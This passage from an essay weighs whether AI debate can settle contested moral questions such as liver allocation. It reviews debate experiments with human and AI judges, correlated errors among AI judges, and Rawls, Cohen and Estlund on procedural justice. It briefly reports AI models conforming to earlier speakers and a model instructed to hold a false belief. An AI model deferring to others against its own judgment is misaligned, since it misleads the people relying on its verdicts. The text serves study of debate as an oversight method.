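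In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges were 60.0% accurate after consultancy, about ten points lower than after debate. Much of the difference came from judges who held mainstream views about the disease. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debates. Sceptical judges also did 4.7 points better with debate, but that gap was small enough to be chance.

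Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the baseline.

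Results with AI judges vary too much to support a general figure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, the AI judges did not consistently improve as the human judges did. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy, more than either their human judges or AI judges without personas.

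Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for some of this variation, based on five pairings of models on code and logic puzzles. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections rather than check them. One such judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after debate. Where debate helped, most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

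Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 points. They rejected right solutions about as often as before. The hospital board would need this kind of information about which errors debate reduces. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a law, and they only hypothesize that the same mechanism works where no program can check the answers.

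Both conditions are hard to apply to the liver case. Someone would need a set of right moral answers to test whether a critic recognises them better than the judge does. A judge can check an objection to a computer program by running the program on the critic's counterexample, but has no similar test for the objection that a patient is owed a comparable chance.

### Measuring moral accuracy without an answer key

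Suppose a debate about the three patients ends with the liver going to Ana, who would die soonest without it. The debate error is zero if the standard is urgency, but 3.5 years if the standard is years gained, since Ana would gain 5.5 years and Ben would have gained 9. Kovařík and Carey's definition works with either standard, but somebody has to supply τ, which is what the debaters disagree about. An organiser who chose a standard in order to score the debate would have decided the question before the debate began.

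In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) conclude that the need for a known answer undercuts the use of debate in contested domains. They propose instead to score how well an AI model defends its verdict. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. An AI judge identified the type of argument in each reply, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and asked the critical questions for that type. Two AI judges then scored whether the model's answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

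This method is useful for exposing a defence that contradicts itself or relies on a false premise, but it does not measure debate error. Henselmans and colleagues designed it so that a utilitarian justification and one based on duties can both score highly if they withstand questioning. Two AI models could therefore defend opposite verdicts about the livers equally well, even though one verdict would be wrong on the trial model.

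An organiser who wants to estimate accuracy could instead test debate on settled cases, meaning moral questions that almost everyone answers the same way. One debater might have to argue that a surgeon may give a liver to whichever patient pays the largest bribe. If such a debate moved judges from the right answer to the wrong one, the organiser would have good reason to abandon the protocol. Judges who kept the right answer would be much weaker evidence in its favour, because they knew the answer from the start and the debate could hardly have helped them discover it. Henselmans and colleagues excluded unambiguous dilemmas from their study because justifying a choice is trivial when one action is obviously preferable.

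Settled cases may also be a poor sample. Monaghan gives the example of a world map in the common Mercator projection, which stretches land far from the equator. Someone using it will correctly conclude that Germany is larger than Belgium, but will also conclude, very wrongly, that Greenland is about as large as Africa. A long record of correct comparisons between neighbouring countries would not reveal this error. In contested questions, unlike settled ones, people's principles conflict, and this may be exactly where judges go wrong.

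Value questions that depend on a checkable fact come closer to real disagreements. Suppose a hospital board opposes ranking patients by years gained only because it believes more patients would die on the waiting list. The simulation behind the British scheme found fewer such deaths, so the board's question has a kind of answer key, and an organiser can count how often debate leads judges to it. Rahman and colleagues' claims are of this kind. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, which matters to anyone deciding whether a clinic should require surgical masks.

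Tests like these measure something decision-makers need, and they are the best available evidence about the factual half of the liver tree, but they give no information about the moral half. If debate is right about the facts 90% of the time, its chance of being right about both the facts and the moral claims could be anything from zero to 90%. People may also disagree about whether a question depends on the fact at all. Someone who thinks every patient is owed a comparable chance will deny that the number of deaths settles the matter, and will object to a test that counts this denial as an error.

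Kovařík and Carey propose that, for the question of where to eat, τ could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be with the choice. Their example suggests another substitute, the judge's own later view. An organiser could similarly return to the judges a month after the liver debate, give them time to read more, and ask whether they still agree with their verdicts. Frequent reversals would count against the protocol, since a judge who reverses a yes-or-no verdict must have been wrong either at first or later.

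Stable verdicts are harder to interpret. If 95% of judges kept their view, nearly all of them might have been right, or nearly all might have shared a lasting mistake. The diner can draw on the experience of eating the meal, but the judge has usually never waited for a liver. The later view is also partly a product of the debate, so it is not a standard independent of the procedure, and an argument that misled the judge during the debate may still do so a month later. The organiser could avoid this by asking people who had studied the question but never saw the debate, though the accuracy of their answers would also be unknown. The later view would carry more weight if, as some philosophers hold, the right answer simply is what people would accept on reflection.

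All three substitutes are better at showing that a protocol is bad than at showing that it is good. A board member who has seen a debate protocol pass these tests might reasonably guess that it is right about contested moral questions between 50% and 70% of the time. If they started out 80% confident in the ranking, a verdict against it should leave them between 63% and 80% confident. The range is wide because nobody has measured how often the protocol is right about such questions.

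### When more judges help

If a single verdict is weak evidence, the organisers might ask many judges and take a majority vote. The case for doing so is the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. It concerns judges who vote independently between two answers, each with the same probability, *p*, of being right. A majority of three is right if all of them are, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Together these make

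3*p*² − 2*p*³

If independent judges are each right 58% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 62% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 95%. As the number of judges grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%.

Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) write in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* that the result "rests on a knife's edge". If each judge is right slightly less than half of the time, a larger panel does worse, and its accuracy tends towards zero. With *p* at 42%, a majority of 101 judges is right only about 5% of the time. Organisers who know the right answers to similar questions can test whether their judges are right more than half of the time. Those who run a debate about livers cannot, and they cannot infer it from a large majority, because they would see one whether the judges tended to be right or wrong.

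On some contested questions, *p* may even be below one half. Suppose most people in one country would find for ranking by years gained, and most people in another would find against it. If there is one right answer for both countries, a typical judge from one of them is more likely to be wrong than right. A large enough panel from that country would almost certainly reach the wrong verdict.

Giving better judges more weight would help if we knew which judges were better. Abramowitz and colleagues describe five experts, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. A simple majority of the five is right 82% of the time. The optimal rule weights each expert's vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the expert's probability of being right. Here the best expert gets more weight than the other four combined, so the rule is right 90% of the time. But it requires an estimate of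 each expert's accuracy.

The experiment on scientific discoveries used people's confidence as a stand-in for that estimate. The researchers combined the votes of small groups of human judges. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence changed these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the best result of any method they tried with people. Most of the improvement after debate came from the debate itself and little from the voting. Individual judges in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time after debate, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 67% of the time. There were too few groups to show why the simple majority fell short of this, but shared mistakes could explain the gap.

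The theorem's other condition is that the judges' errors are independent, and AI judges clearly violate it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is ρ, the panel carries roughly as much statistical information as

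*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, that is about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, another 2026 study, has its main result in its title, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also reports that the best single judge outperformed the panel. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three AI models made trading calls on the same stocks. Had their errors been independent, a majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual figure was 59.9%, because the models nearly always made the same mistakes.

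Judges of a single debate can also err together because they all read the same transcript. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that the classic theorem requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence, which can be misleading. Suppose a transcript favours the right answer 70% of the time and each judge reads it correctly 80% of the time. One judge is then right in 62% of cases, including those where misreading a misleading transcript happens to give the right answer. A panel of a thousand is right in almost exactly 70%, and adding more judges cannot raise that figure. To improve on it, the organisers would have to run new debates, with debaters who do not overlook the same considerations.

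Letting the judges talk to each other might make each of them more accurate, but it would make their votes less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between accuracy and independence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, discussion after the debate barely changed the accuracy of human groups, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. It raised the accuracy of seven-judge AI panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel contained different models with different personas. Panels of copies of one model did no better after discussion, and in panels of three copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong one. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy under any method of voting or discussion.

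Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For contested moral questions, those examples would have to come from the same substitutes as before, with the same weaknesses. The jury theorem also cannot help anyone who doubts that there is a right answer about the livers. A later version of Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* identifies the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption behind all such theorems. Without that assumption, *p* is undefined rather than merely unknown, because the judges have nothing to be right about.

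## Debate as a pure procedure: when fair conditions make the verdict right

Someone who doubts that there is a right answer about the livers can still think the question is worth debating. They may believe that a fair debate makes its verdict right, just as fair bets make the final division of the winnings fair.

### The claim at full strength

On this gambling model, neither "permissible" nor "not permissible" is the right answer before the debate begins. Everyone accepts the survival forecasts and knows what their own principles imply, but they still disagree about how much a comparable chance of a liver should count. A better-informed person could not settle this, because there is nothing further to find out. The hospital still owes them a fair way to end the dispute. If both sides have equal chances to put their case to an unbiased judge, the verdict is right only because the procedure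 was fair.

The model appeals to people who expect moral disagreement to last. Joshua Cohen, in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), quotes the philosopher Stuart Hampshire: "Outcomes are by their nature open to dispute, but processes need not be." Cohen argues against this view, but it has obvious attractions for a hospital board. Members who will never agree on how to allocate livers might still agree on how to debate the question.

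The legal philosopher David Luban makes a similar argument about international courts, which Poama discusses in *The Globalization of What?* (2012). Luban argued that international tribunals cannot get their legitimacy from the shaky political authority that creates them, and that "their rightness depends on their fairness". He thought the three acquittals at the first Nuremberg trial were the best thing that could have happened, because they proved that it was not a show trial. Poama replies that a criminal verdict is right because it punishes the guilty and spares the innocent. That reply doesn't work for a question that has no independent standard. Luban's point about acquittals also applies to debates. If the board would have ignored a verdict against the ranking, the liver debate was a show trial even if the speeches were fair.

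The gambling model gives a verdict far more weight than the trial model does. On the trial model, if judges are right 58% of the time, a board member who was 80% confident that the ranking was permissible should still be 74% confident after a verdict against it. On the gambling model, a fair debate makes its verdict right, so there is no accuracy figure to put into Bayes' rule, and the original 80% could only have been a forecast of the verdict. After a verdict against the ranking, the board member should be as sure that it is impermissible as they are that the debate was fair. If they are 95% sure that it was fair, the other 5% is the chance that the question still has no answer, not that the ranking is permissible.

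The organisers only have to check that the debate was fair, so they no longer need settled cases or any other substitute for an answer key. Rawls saw a similar practical advantage in pure procedure, which spares people from tracking endlessly varied circumstances and judging every change in who has what.

But Rawls would probably not have applied the gambling model to a single liver. He used pure procedure for the shares that people acquire by cooperating under fair institutions. He contrasted this with *allocative justice*, which concerns dividing a given stock of goods among particular people with known needs and no prior claims on it. In such cases he thought it natural to distribute by need, or even to maximise satisfaction, unless people prefer equality. Each of these is an independent standard. One liver with three patients waiting fits his description of allocative justice closely.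 The gambling model is more plausible if the debate is about a rule that the hospital will follow for years, before anyone knows who will need a liver. But its defender still has to argue that no independent standard applies to the rule, and Rawls offers little help with that.

### Why the bets have to take place

Rawls says that a fair procedure passes its fairness on to the outcome "only when it is actually carried out". In the evening of gambling, the final division of the £300 is fair because it arose from fair bets. Calling a division fair merely because fair bets could have produced it "would permit far too much", since fair bets could produce any division. Even if one player pocketed all the money while the others were out of the room, the resulting division would count as fair.

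The same reasoning applies to debates. A fair debate about the ranking could end either way, so the hospital has to hold one and can't support the ranking by saying that a debate could have favoured it.

Skipping the debate would matter much less on the trial model. Suppose a forecasting system predicts judges' verdicts correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the judge is right. If judges are right 58% of the time, the forecasts are right about 57% of the time, so a board in a hurry could use the forecast and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy. On the gambling model, the board would lose what makes the verdict right, just as a player cannot collect £10 by proving that they would probably have won the next bet.

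Whether a simulation counts as a debate depends on the rules that people accepted. If the rules call for a human judge, an AI system that imitates the judge only predicts what that person would have decided. If everyone agreed to an AI judge, a debate decided by that system is a real one. The organisers therefore cannot replace the judge once people have agreed to the rules, even with a system that nearly always gives the same answers.

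This is a serious problem for debate as a training method, because a trained system answers new questions without a debate. On the gambling model, its new answers have no standing, however closely they match the verdicts that fair debates would have produced. There may be a way round this. Rawls held that people should judge the general arrangement of institutions rather than each transaction within it. The hospital could hold one real debate on whether to adopt the ranking, then apply the ranking to each liver without further debate. It could also hold a real debate on whether to rely on a trained system for a certain class of questions. That debate would give the system's answers standing, but only on the questions it covered.

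A debate held under unfair conditions also does not make its verdict right. Suppose the judge took a bribe to rule for the ranking, and everyone later agrees that an honest judge would have ruled for it too. On the trial model, that agreement is some evidence that the ranking is permissible, but on the gambling model it is irrelevant, because the debate before an honest judge never happened. The question stays open until somebody holds a fair debate, so the opposite verdict is not right either.

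This result is harsh when the fault is small, such as one debater losing ten seconds of speaking time. Rawls ends his description of fair bets with "and so on", which doesn't settle how much unfairness is too much. A defender of the gambling model needs a threshold of fairness, and a debate that just met it would produce the right verdict, while one that fell just short would produce a worthless one.

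### A procedure that nobody carries out

Rawls's own theory of justice seems to break his rule that a pure procedure must actually be carried out for its result to be just. The theory relies on the *original position*, an imaginary meeting at which people choose principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about human affairs but not their own wealth, talents or values, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls calls the meeting "purely hypothetical" and says that nothing like it need ever take place. But he also says that any agreement reached there is fair, which allows his theory to use pure procedural justice "from the beginning". It is hard to see why a hypothetical agreement should make principles just if a debate must actually be held to make its verdict right.

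Part of the answer is that fair bets could produce any division of the money, so only the bets actually made can determine which division is fair. In contrast, Rawls hoped to show that the parties in the original position have only one choice consistent with the full description of their situation. He wanted "a kind of moral geometry", but admitted that his reasoning fell far short of it. If the description leaves only one choice, anybody can work it out by reasoning, and gathering real people would add nothing. Rawls says that we can simulate the parties' reflections by deliberately following the same constraints.

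The two procedures also produce different things. The original position yields general principles for judging institutions and does not assign incomes. What a particular person may fairly keep still depends on what people actually did under just institutions, which is the kind of case Rawls stated his rule for. Poama similarly reads the original position as a pure procedure that comes before any particular institution and helps justify the choice among institutions.

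Even so, the original position is a less pure procedure than gambling. Gamblers have to accept whatever division the bets produce. Rawls wanted the original position to have conditions that people widely think reasonable, but he also wanted the resulting principles to fit our considered judgments about justice. If the principles clashed badly with those judgments, this would count against his description of the original position.

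In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls (1980) presented his theory of justice as a Kantian form of constructivism. *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism* interprets these lectures as holding that moral truth is correspondence with facts that a procedure determines. On this reading, a procedure can settle what is just without anyone carrying it out, though the paper notes a surprising lack of consensus about how to interpret the lectures.

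The original position is therefore a better precedent than gambling for someone who wants simulated AI debates to make an answer right. But they would have to show that their conditions allow only one verdict and defend those conditions against alternatives. This is difficult even with simple imaginary procedures. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains, the economist John Harsanyi also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximise average well-being. Rawls gave the parties different motives and concluded that they would choose his principles instead. One of these, the difference principle, allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

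Such details matter a lot when deciding whether Ana, Ben or Carla gets the liver. Suppose the person deciding has an equal chance of being any of the three.

| Who gets the liver | Average years of life for the three | Years of life for whoever dies soonest |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.7 | 3 |
| Ben | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 6.2 | 0.5 |

Someone who maximises the average result, as Harsanyi recommends, gives the liver to Ben, while someone who makes the worst result as good as possible gives it to Ana. This is only an illustration, since Rawls did not intend his principles for decisions about a single liver. But both procedures treat the three patients identically and still give different answers. A developer who simulated a million debates under one set of conditions would therefore need an argument for using those conditions.

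### Opposite verdicts from fair debates

If one player wins all £300 on Monday and another wins it all on Tuesday, both results can be fair. Rawls claims only that the final distribution from gambling is "fair, or at least not unfair", and many different distributions can be fair in that sense. Opposite verdicts on the same question, however, cannot both be right. If a fair debate on Monday made it true that the hospital may use the ranking, and a fair debate on Tuesday made it true that it may not, the same ranking would be both permissible and impermissible.

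This puzzle matters more if fair debates on the same question can end differently, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, give reason to think they can. They collected everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. AI models then discussed who was to blame, in more than 30,000 debates. There was no human judge, and nobody assigned the models opposing sides. The models had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts, with instructions to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to reach agreement.

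The main experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. When Claude spoke before GPT-4.1, the two agreed in the first round of debate nearly 90% of the time, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first and 66% when they answered simultaneously. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate the influences on each verdict. They estimated that each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by about 9 and Gemini's by about 5, but hardly changed Claude's.

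Speaking order also affected the verdict. When all three models debated, they cleared the writer of blame in over 70% of dilemmas if GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so chance may explain the result for any single dilemma, but it is unlikely to explain a large shift across all 1,000. When GPT-4.1 judged the full set three times on its own, it cleared the writer in 77%, 76% and 75% of cases.

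A defender of the gambling model can answer that these debates were unfair, because speaking order gave some models more influence, and so did not make their verdicts right. Having the models answer simultaneously removes the advantage of speaking first, but influence can still be very unequal. In the simultaneous debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 abandoned its opening verdict in only 0.6% of the 1,000 dilemmas, while Gemini did so in 41%. This imbalance was not obviously unfair, since both models had the same number of turns and a debater may have good reasons for standing firm.

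The wording of the task may also matter. When answering alone, Gemini cleared the writer in about 27% of dilemmas. When given instructions for a debate, it cleared the writer in just over half in the first round, before it had seen another model's answer. An organiser could defend either wording as fair to both sides.

The experiment does not show how often the outcome of a debate about livers would change if a human were judging, because the models were trying to agree and much of the order effect came from one model following another. But the contradiction requires only two fair debates with opposite verdicts. Such a pair would not be hard to find, since careful human judges differ about whether a patient is owed a comparable chance.

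### A verdict for one group, or a decision

One way to avoid the contradiction is to limit each verdict to one group. Monday's debate would make the ranking permissible for one hospital, and Tuesday's would make it impermissible for another, just as people should drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France.

The organisers then have to say who belongs to the group. A law article titled *Procedural justice* (not the *Lexicon* entry of the same name) argues that a procedure is usually fair only if the people it will bind have a reasonable opportunity to take part. Britain has one national list for most liver patients, so the relevant group would include everyone who might need a liver, and many of them are too ill or too young to join a debate. The organisers also need the right to hold the debate. Poama repeats an example from the philosopher Antony Duff, in which a man's neighbours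 take it upon themselves to try him for adultery. He may be guilty, and their procedure may be fair, but its fairness does not give them the right to judge him. Similarly, a fair debate among AI researchers would not by itself settle what a hospital may do.

Tying verdicts to groups does not help if the same group debates the question twice. Rawls describes the distribution after the last bet as the fair one, which suggests that the latest verdict should replace earlier ones. But then the losing side has a reason to keep asking for more debates. If opponents of the ranking have an independent 42% chance of winning each debate, they have a 93% chance of winning at least one of five. If they can stop as soon as they win, they will usually get the verdict they want, even though every debate was fair. The rules therefore have to fix in advance how many debates there will be and which one counts.

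Another way to avoid the contradiction is to read the verdict as a decision about what the hospital will do, rather than a truth about what is permissible. A parliament can pass a law one year and repeal it the next without contradicting itself. This reading also fits how people often respond to losing. Cohen accepts that people will tolerate an outcome they find objectionable if they had a fair chance to make their case. They comply but still think the outcome is wrong. If a fair debate made its verdict true, nobody who accepted that the debate was fair could reasonably think the verdict was wrong. A board member can, however, follow a decision and still campaign for a different one next year.

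The decision reading is more plausible, but it gives up part of the original claim. A nurse who asks whether it is morally acceptable to pass over the patient who would die soonest learns only that the hospital chose this rule fairly. The reading also suits some uses of debate better than others. A hospital board has decisions to make and the authority to make them, but an AI system that answers moral questions for the public usually has no such authority over the people who ask, so its answers are hard to see as decisions made for them.

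### Fairness is already a moral standard

Deciding what counts as a fair debate is itself a moral question, and it may not be easier than the disputed one that the gambling model seems to replace. Hardly anyone objects to Rawls's conditions for fair bets, but the conditions for a fair debate on values may be as controversial as the verdict.

Cohen complains that defenders of procedural views often fail to explain what makes a procedure fair. If unconstrained majority rule were fair, for example, a majority with the right preferences could fairly approve slavery. Cohen's main concern is how people justify the procedure itself, though whether the gambling model can rule out such results is a further problem. He calls a value procedural if people can use it to assess procedures regardless of their results, and he argues that such values are not enough to justify a procedure.

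One of Cohen's examples is a society with several religions whose members all agree to settle disputes democratically. The majority then passes a constitutional amendment requiring worship on Sunday. Everybody can still vote and speak against it. But some citizens believe that God requires them to worship on another day, and Cohen asks how they could have consented to a process that might realistically lead to such a law. One could reply that a fairer form of democracy would require broad agreement before changing anything to do with religion. Cohen answers that this "gives away the game", because the reason for calling that form fairer is that religious freedom is important, which is a view about results.

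A patient with a second chronic illness could make the same complaint about the liver debate. This patient would find it hard to accept a procedure as fair if one of its two possible verdicts left them with almost no chance of a liver. The organisers might respond by letting the hospital adopt the ranking only if a panel of judges is unanimous. That would protect the patient, but the organisers would be acting on a view about how much a chance at a liver matters, which is what the debate is about.

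Cohen also suggests that people think they are entitled to a hearing because they have an interest in expressing their deepest convictions and in having others recognise them as equals. Anyone who accepts equal access to the debate for this reason cannot also accept an argument within it that some people's interests count for less. But debaters may disagree about which arguments break this rule. One may argue that ranking patients by years of life gained breaks it, because the ranking gives less weight to patients who were already ill. The other will say that the ranking gives every year of life the same weight, whoever lives it. To enforce the rule, the judge has to take a side on the ranking.

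Cohen applies the same argument to the original position, which he thinks is misleadingly called procedural rather than substantive. Rawls assumes that the parties care about being able to form and revise their own idea of a good life, and this assumption helps produce principles that protect freedom of conscience. Cohen doubts that the procedure would be any less fair without the assumption. *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) similarly argues that social contract theories like those of Hobbes and Rawls are either purely procedural but not just, or just but only derivatively procedural. Rawls came close to agreeing in his 1995 reply to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, where he held that the justice of a procedure depends on the justice of its likely outcome, and set aside gambling as a special case.

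Defenders of the gambling model have a good reply to part of this. The definition of a pure procedure allows its conditions to have moral content. The ban on cheating is a moral rule that doesn't imply any particular player should win, just as equal speaking time is a moral requirement that implies nothing about livers. A debate can therefore be a pure procedure if people agree on what makes it fair and that agreement leaves the disputed question open. Suppose a charity has money for one of two projects, and its members think neither has the better claim. They could accept equal time and an unbiased judge without favouring either project, and the verdict could be right simply because the debate was fair.

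The reply is weaker when people's views about fairness depend on their views about the question. They could first debate the conditions, but that debate would need fair conditions of its own, and so on. At some point they must agree on conditions without another debate. Hampshire thought that people could agree on procedures even where they could not agree on results. Cohen argues only that if lasting moral disagreement leaves room for agreement on fair procedures, it also leaves room for agreement on many other questions of justice. Cohen notes that a nihilist could accept this connection and expect agreement on neither.

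Both sides of the liver debate could probably accept equal turns and a judge with no financial interest in the result. They might disagree about whether patients waiting for a liver should sit on the panel, or about how to divide the time between a large group of patients who would gain from the ranking and a small group who would lose. Someone who cares most about total years of life may want to give the larger group more time, while someone who thinks every patient is owed a comparable chance may want the groups to have equal time. The organisers would have to choose between these two options before the debate could start.

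## Positions between pure and imperfect procedure

Organisers have to take a moral position on speaking time before a debate can start. They could take a few more moral positions at that stage and leave only the remaining questions to the debate. For example, they might rule out some verdicts, or require the debate to tend to favour good answers as well as be fair. Philosophers have developed several views of this kind, mostly to explain the authority of democratic votes.

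### Fair debates within a permitted range

Rawls proposed to treat the distribution of income as a matter of pure procedure, but he added a limit. Whatever distribution a just system produces is just, he wrote, "at least so long as it is within a certain range". Later in the same book he applied a similar idea to legislation and called it quasi-pure procedural justice. Principles of justice often permit a range of policies, and a policy within that range is just if a legislature acting under a just constitution has actually enacted it. For example, the principles exclude extreme rates of saving for future generations but do not set a rate, so legislators have to choose one.

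Suppose a hospital gives some livers to the most urgent patients and the rest to those who would gain the most years. Suppose also that justice requires the urgent share to be between 30% and 60%. If a fair debate on Monday ends with 40%, that share is just. A fair debate on Tuesday could end with 55% without any contradiction, because both shares were permissible all along and each debate only selects one. But a verdict of 80% is unjust, however fair the debate was. If *o* is the winning share, the debate error is

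max(0, 0.3 − *o*, *o* − 0.6)

This is zero for 40% and 55%, and 0.2 for 80%. The formula doesn't include anything about how the debate went, so the range is an independent standard that people can state before the debate and use to check its result. A quasi-pure debate is an imperfect procedure for staying inside the range, and close to a pure one for choosing a point within it. Only the trial model applies if the range shrinks to a single share, and only the gambling model applies if it grows to include every share.

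Rawls does not treat the choice within the range as fully pure procedural justice either. He calls the majority's decision there "practically authoritative, though not definitive", because the vote does not literally define the right result. Someone who argued for 55% cannot prove from the shared principles that 40% is wrong, but does not have to agree that 40% is the best share.

A verdict outside the range is unjust, but people may still have to follow it. Rawls thinks citizens of a nearly just society normally have a duty to obey an unjust law if the injustice is not too great, since every workable procedure will sometimes decide against them. The duty is doubtful for minorities that have suffered injustice for many years, and it does not require anyone to give up basic liberties. By this reasoning, hospital staff might have to accept an urgent share of 65%, but probably not a rule that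 sold livers to the highest bidder.

The main difficulty is agreeing on the range of permitted rules. Someone who thinks every patient has a claim to a comparable chance may hold that ranking purely by years gained falls outside the range, while a utilitarian may hold that it is the only permitted rule. Also, whether the hospital *may* rank its patients by years gained is a question about what the range includes, and no debate can make an answer to that question right. A fair debate can settle only which of the permitted rules the hospital will use.

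### Why not toss a coin?

A coin toss gives each answer the same chance, and neither side can win by being more eloquent. If fairness were all that made a verdict right, the hospital could toss a coin to decide whether to adopt the ranking, instead of holding a debate. The philosopher David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, uses this argument against the view that elections have authority only because they are fair. Everyone has the same chance of changing the result of a coin toss, which is zero. Since hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, Estlund infers that people expect votes to produce better decisions than coin tosses.

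Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, uses a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip" to answer the possible reply that discussion makes a procedure fairer by letting people think their views through before the decision. The hospital could hold the whole debate, with equal time for both sides, and then toss a coin instead of asking the judge. This would be just as fair, but it would seem to waste the debate, because the judge was supposed to respond to the better reasons. Estlund argues that if some reasons are better than others, they are better by a standard that the debate did not create.

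Votes, unlike coin flips, tend to select what most people think best. Estlund regards this as a modest standard for outcomes, not as part of fairness. A debate with a single judge would lack this advantage, because the judge may disagree with most people.

The coin-toss argument does not prove that there is a right answer about the livers. Some people may object to a coin toss only because they want reasons for the decision. Others object because they already believe that some answers are better, which is what the argument was meant to establish. The charity's members could toss a coin between their two equally deserving projects without qualms. A consistent defender of the gambling model could also accept a coin toss for the livers, though it would be hard to explain to the patients.

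Estlund calls his own view epistemic proceduralism, where "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. On this view, a decision has authority if the procedure behind it is better than chance at finding right answers and is about the best of the procedures acceptable from every qualified point of view. Some points of view don't qualify, so an objection based on the belief that one's own race has a right to rule, for example, carries no weight.

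On this view, a verdict can bind people without giving them much reason to believe it. The board member who was still 74% confident in the ranking after a judge had rejected it normally has to follow the verdict, like the jailer who doubts a conviction, but may go on thinking that the judge was wrong. Estlund contrasts this with Rousseau's view that citizens who lose a properly conducted vote should conclude that they were mistaken. Rawls sides with Estlund, writing that citizens submit their conduct to a vote but not their judgment.

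Even if a tendency to be right matters this much, Estlund denies that whoever is right most often should therefore decide. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The hospital's AI adviser might have excellent moral judgement, but patients who reasonably doubted this would not have to obey it. A debate could have more authority than the adviser, even if it were less accurate, because people who disagree about which adviser to trust might all accept a debate.

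Organisers who claim this authority for AI debate would need evidence, acceptable to both sides, that it does better than a coin toss. Agreeing on such evidence may be easier than agreeing on the right answer. Estlund imagines a group deciding whether to hike to the other side of an island. Its members may disagree about what would make the hike worthwhile but still agree to send scouts ahead, since everyone will choose better after hearing what is there. Similarly, both sides of the liver dispute could agree that a debate that exposes false survival forecasts will improve the verdict by either side's standard.

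That agreement covers only the factual half of the question, and we still have no known correct answers against which to check the moral half. Being better than chance is also a weak requirement, as Monaghan's weighted coin showed. Estlund's other requirement is that no procedure everyone could accept is more accurate. If debate were right 51% of the time and a panel of doctors 60%, and everyone could accept either procedure, the debate would have no authority.

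### Knowledge without an independent standard

In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Fabienne Peter (2008) classifies Estlund's view as a kind of imperfect procedure because it relies on a standard that a vote can fail to meet. Peter agrees that democratic discussion produces knowledge, but denies that this requires an independent standard.

Peter answers the coin-toss argument by pointing out that discussion does more than select an outcome. People also learn what the problem is, find new options and revise what they want. A coin toss between adopting the ranking and rejecting it would never have led anyone to suggest dividing the livers between urgent patients and those who would gain the most years. Peter concedes that purely fairness-based theories have not explained this learning well, and borrows an explanation from the philosopher of science Helen Longino. On Longino's account, a claim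 counts as knowledge because it has survived the right kind of criticism, and not because it matches a truth that the criticism was supposed to track. The criticism has to meet four conditions:

- There are publicly recognised places to challenge evidence, methods and assumptions.
- People who make a claim and people who criticise it respond to each other.
- Everyone can appeal to public standards for judging claims, and can criticise those standards too.
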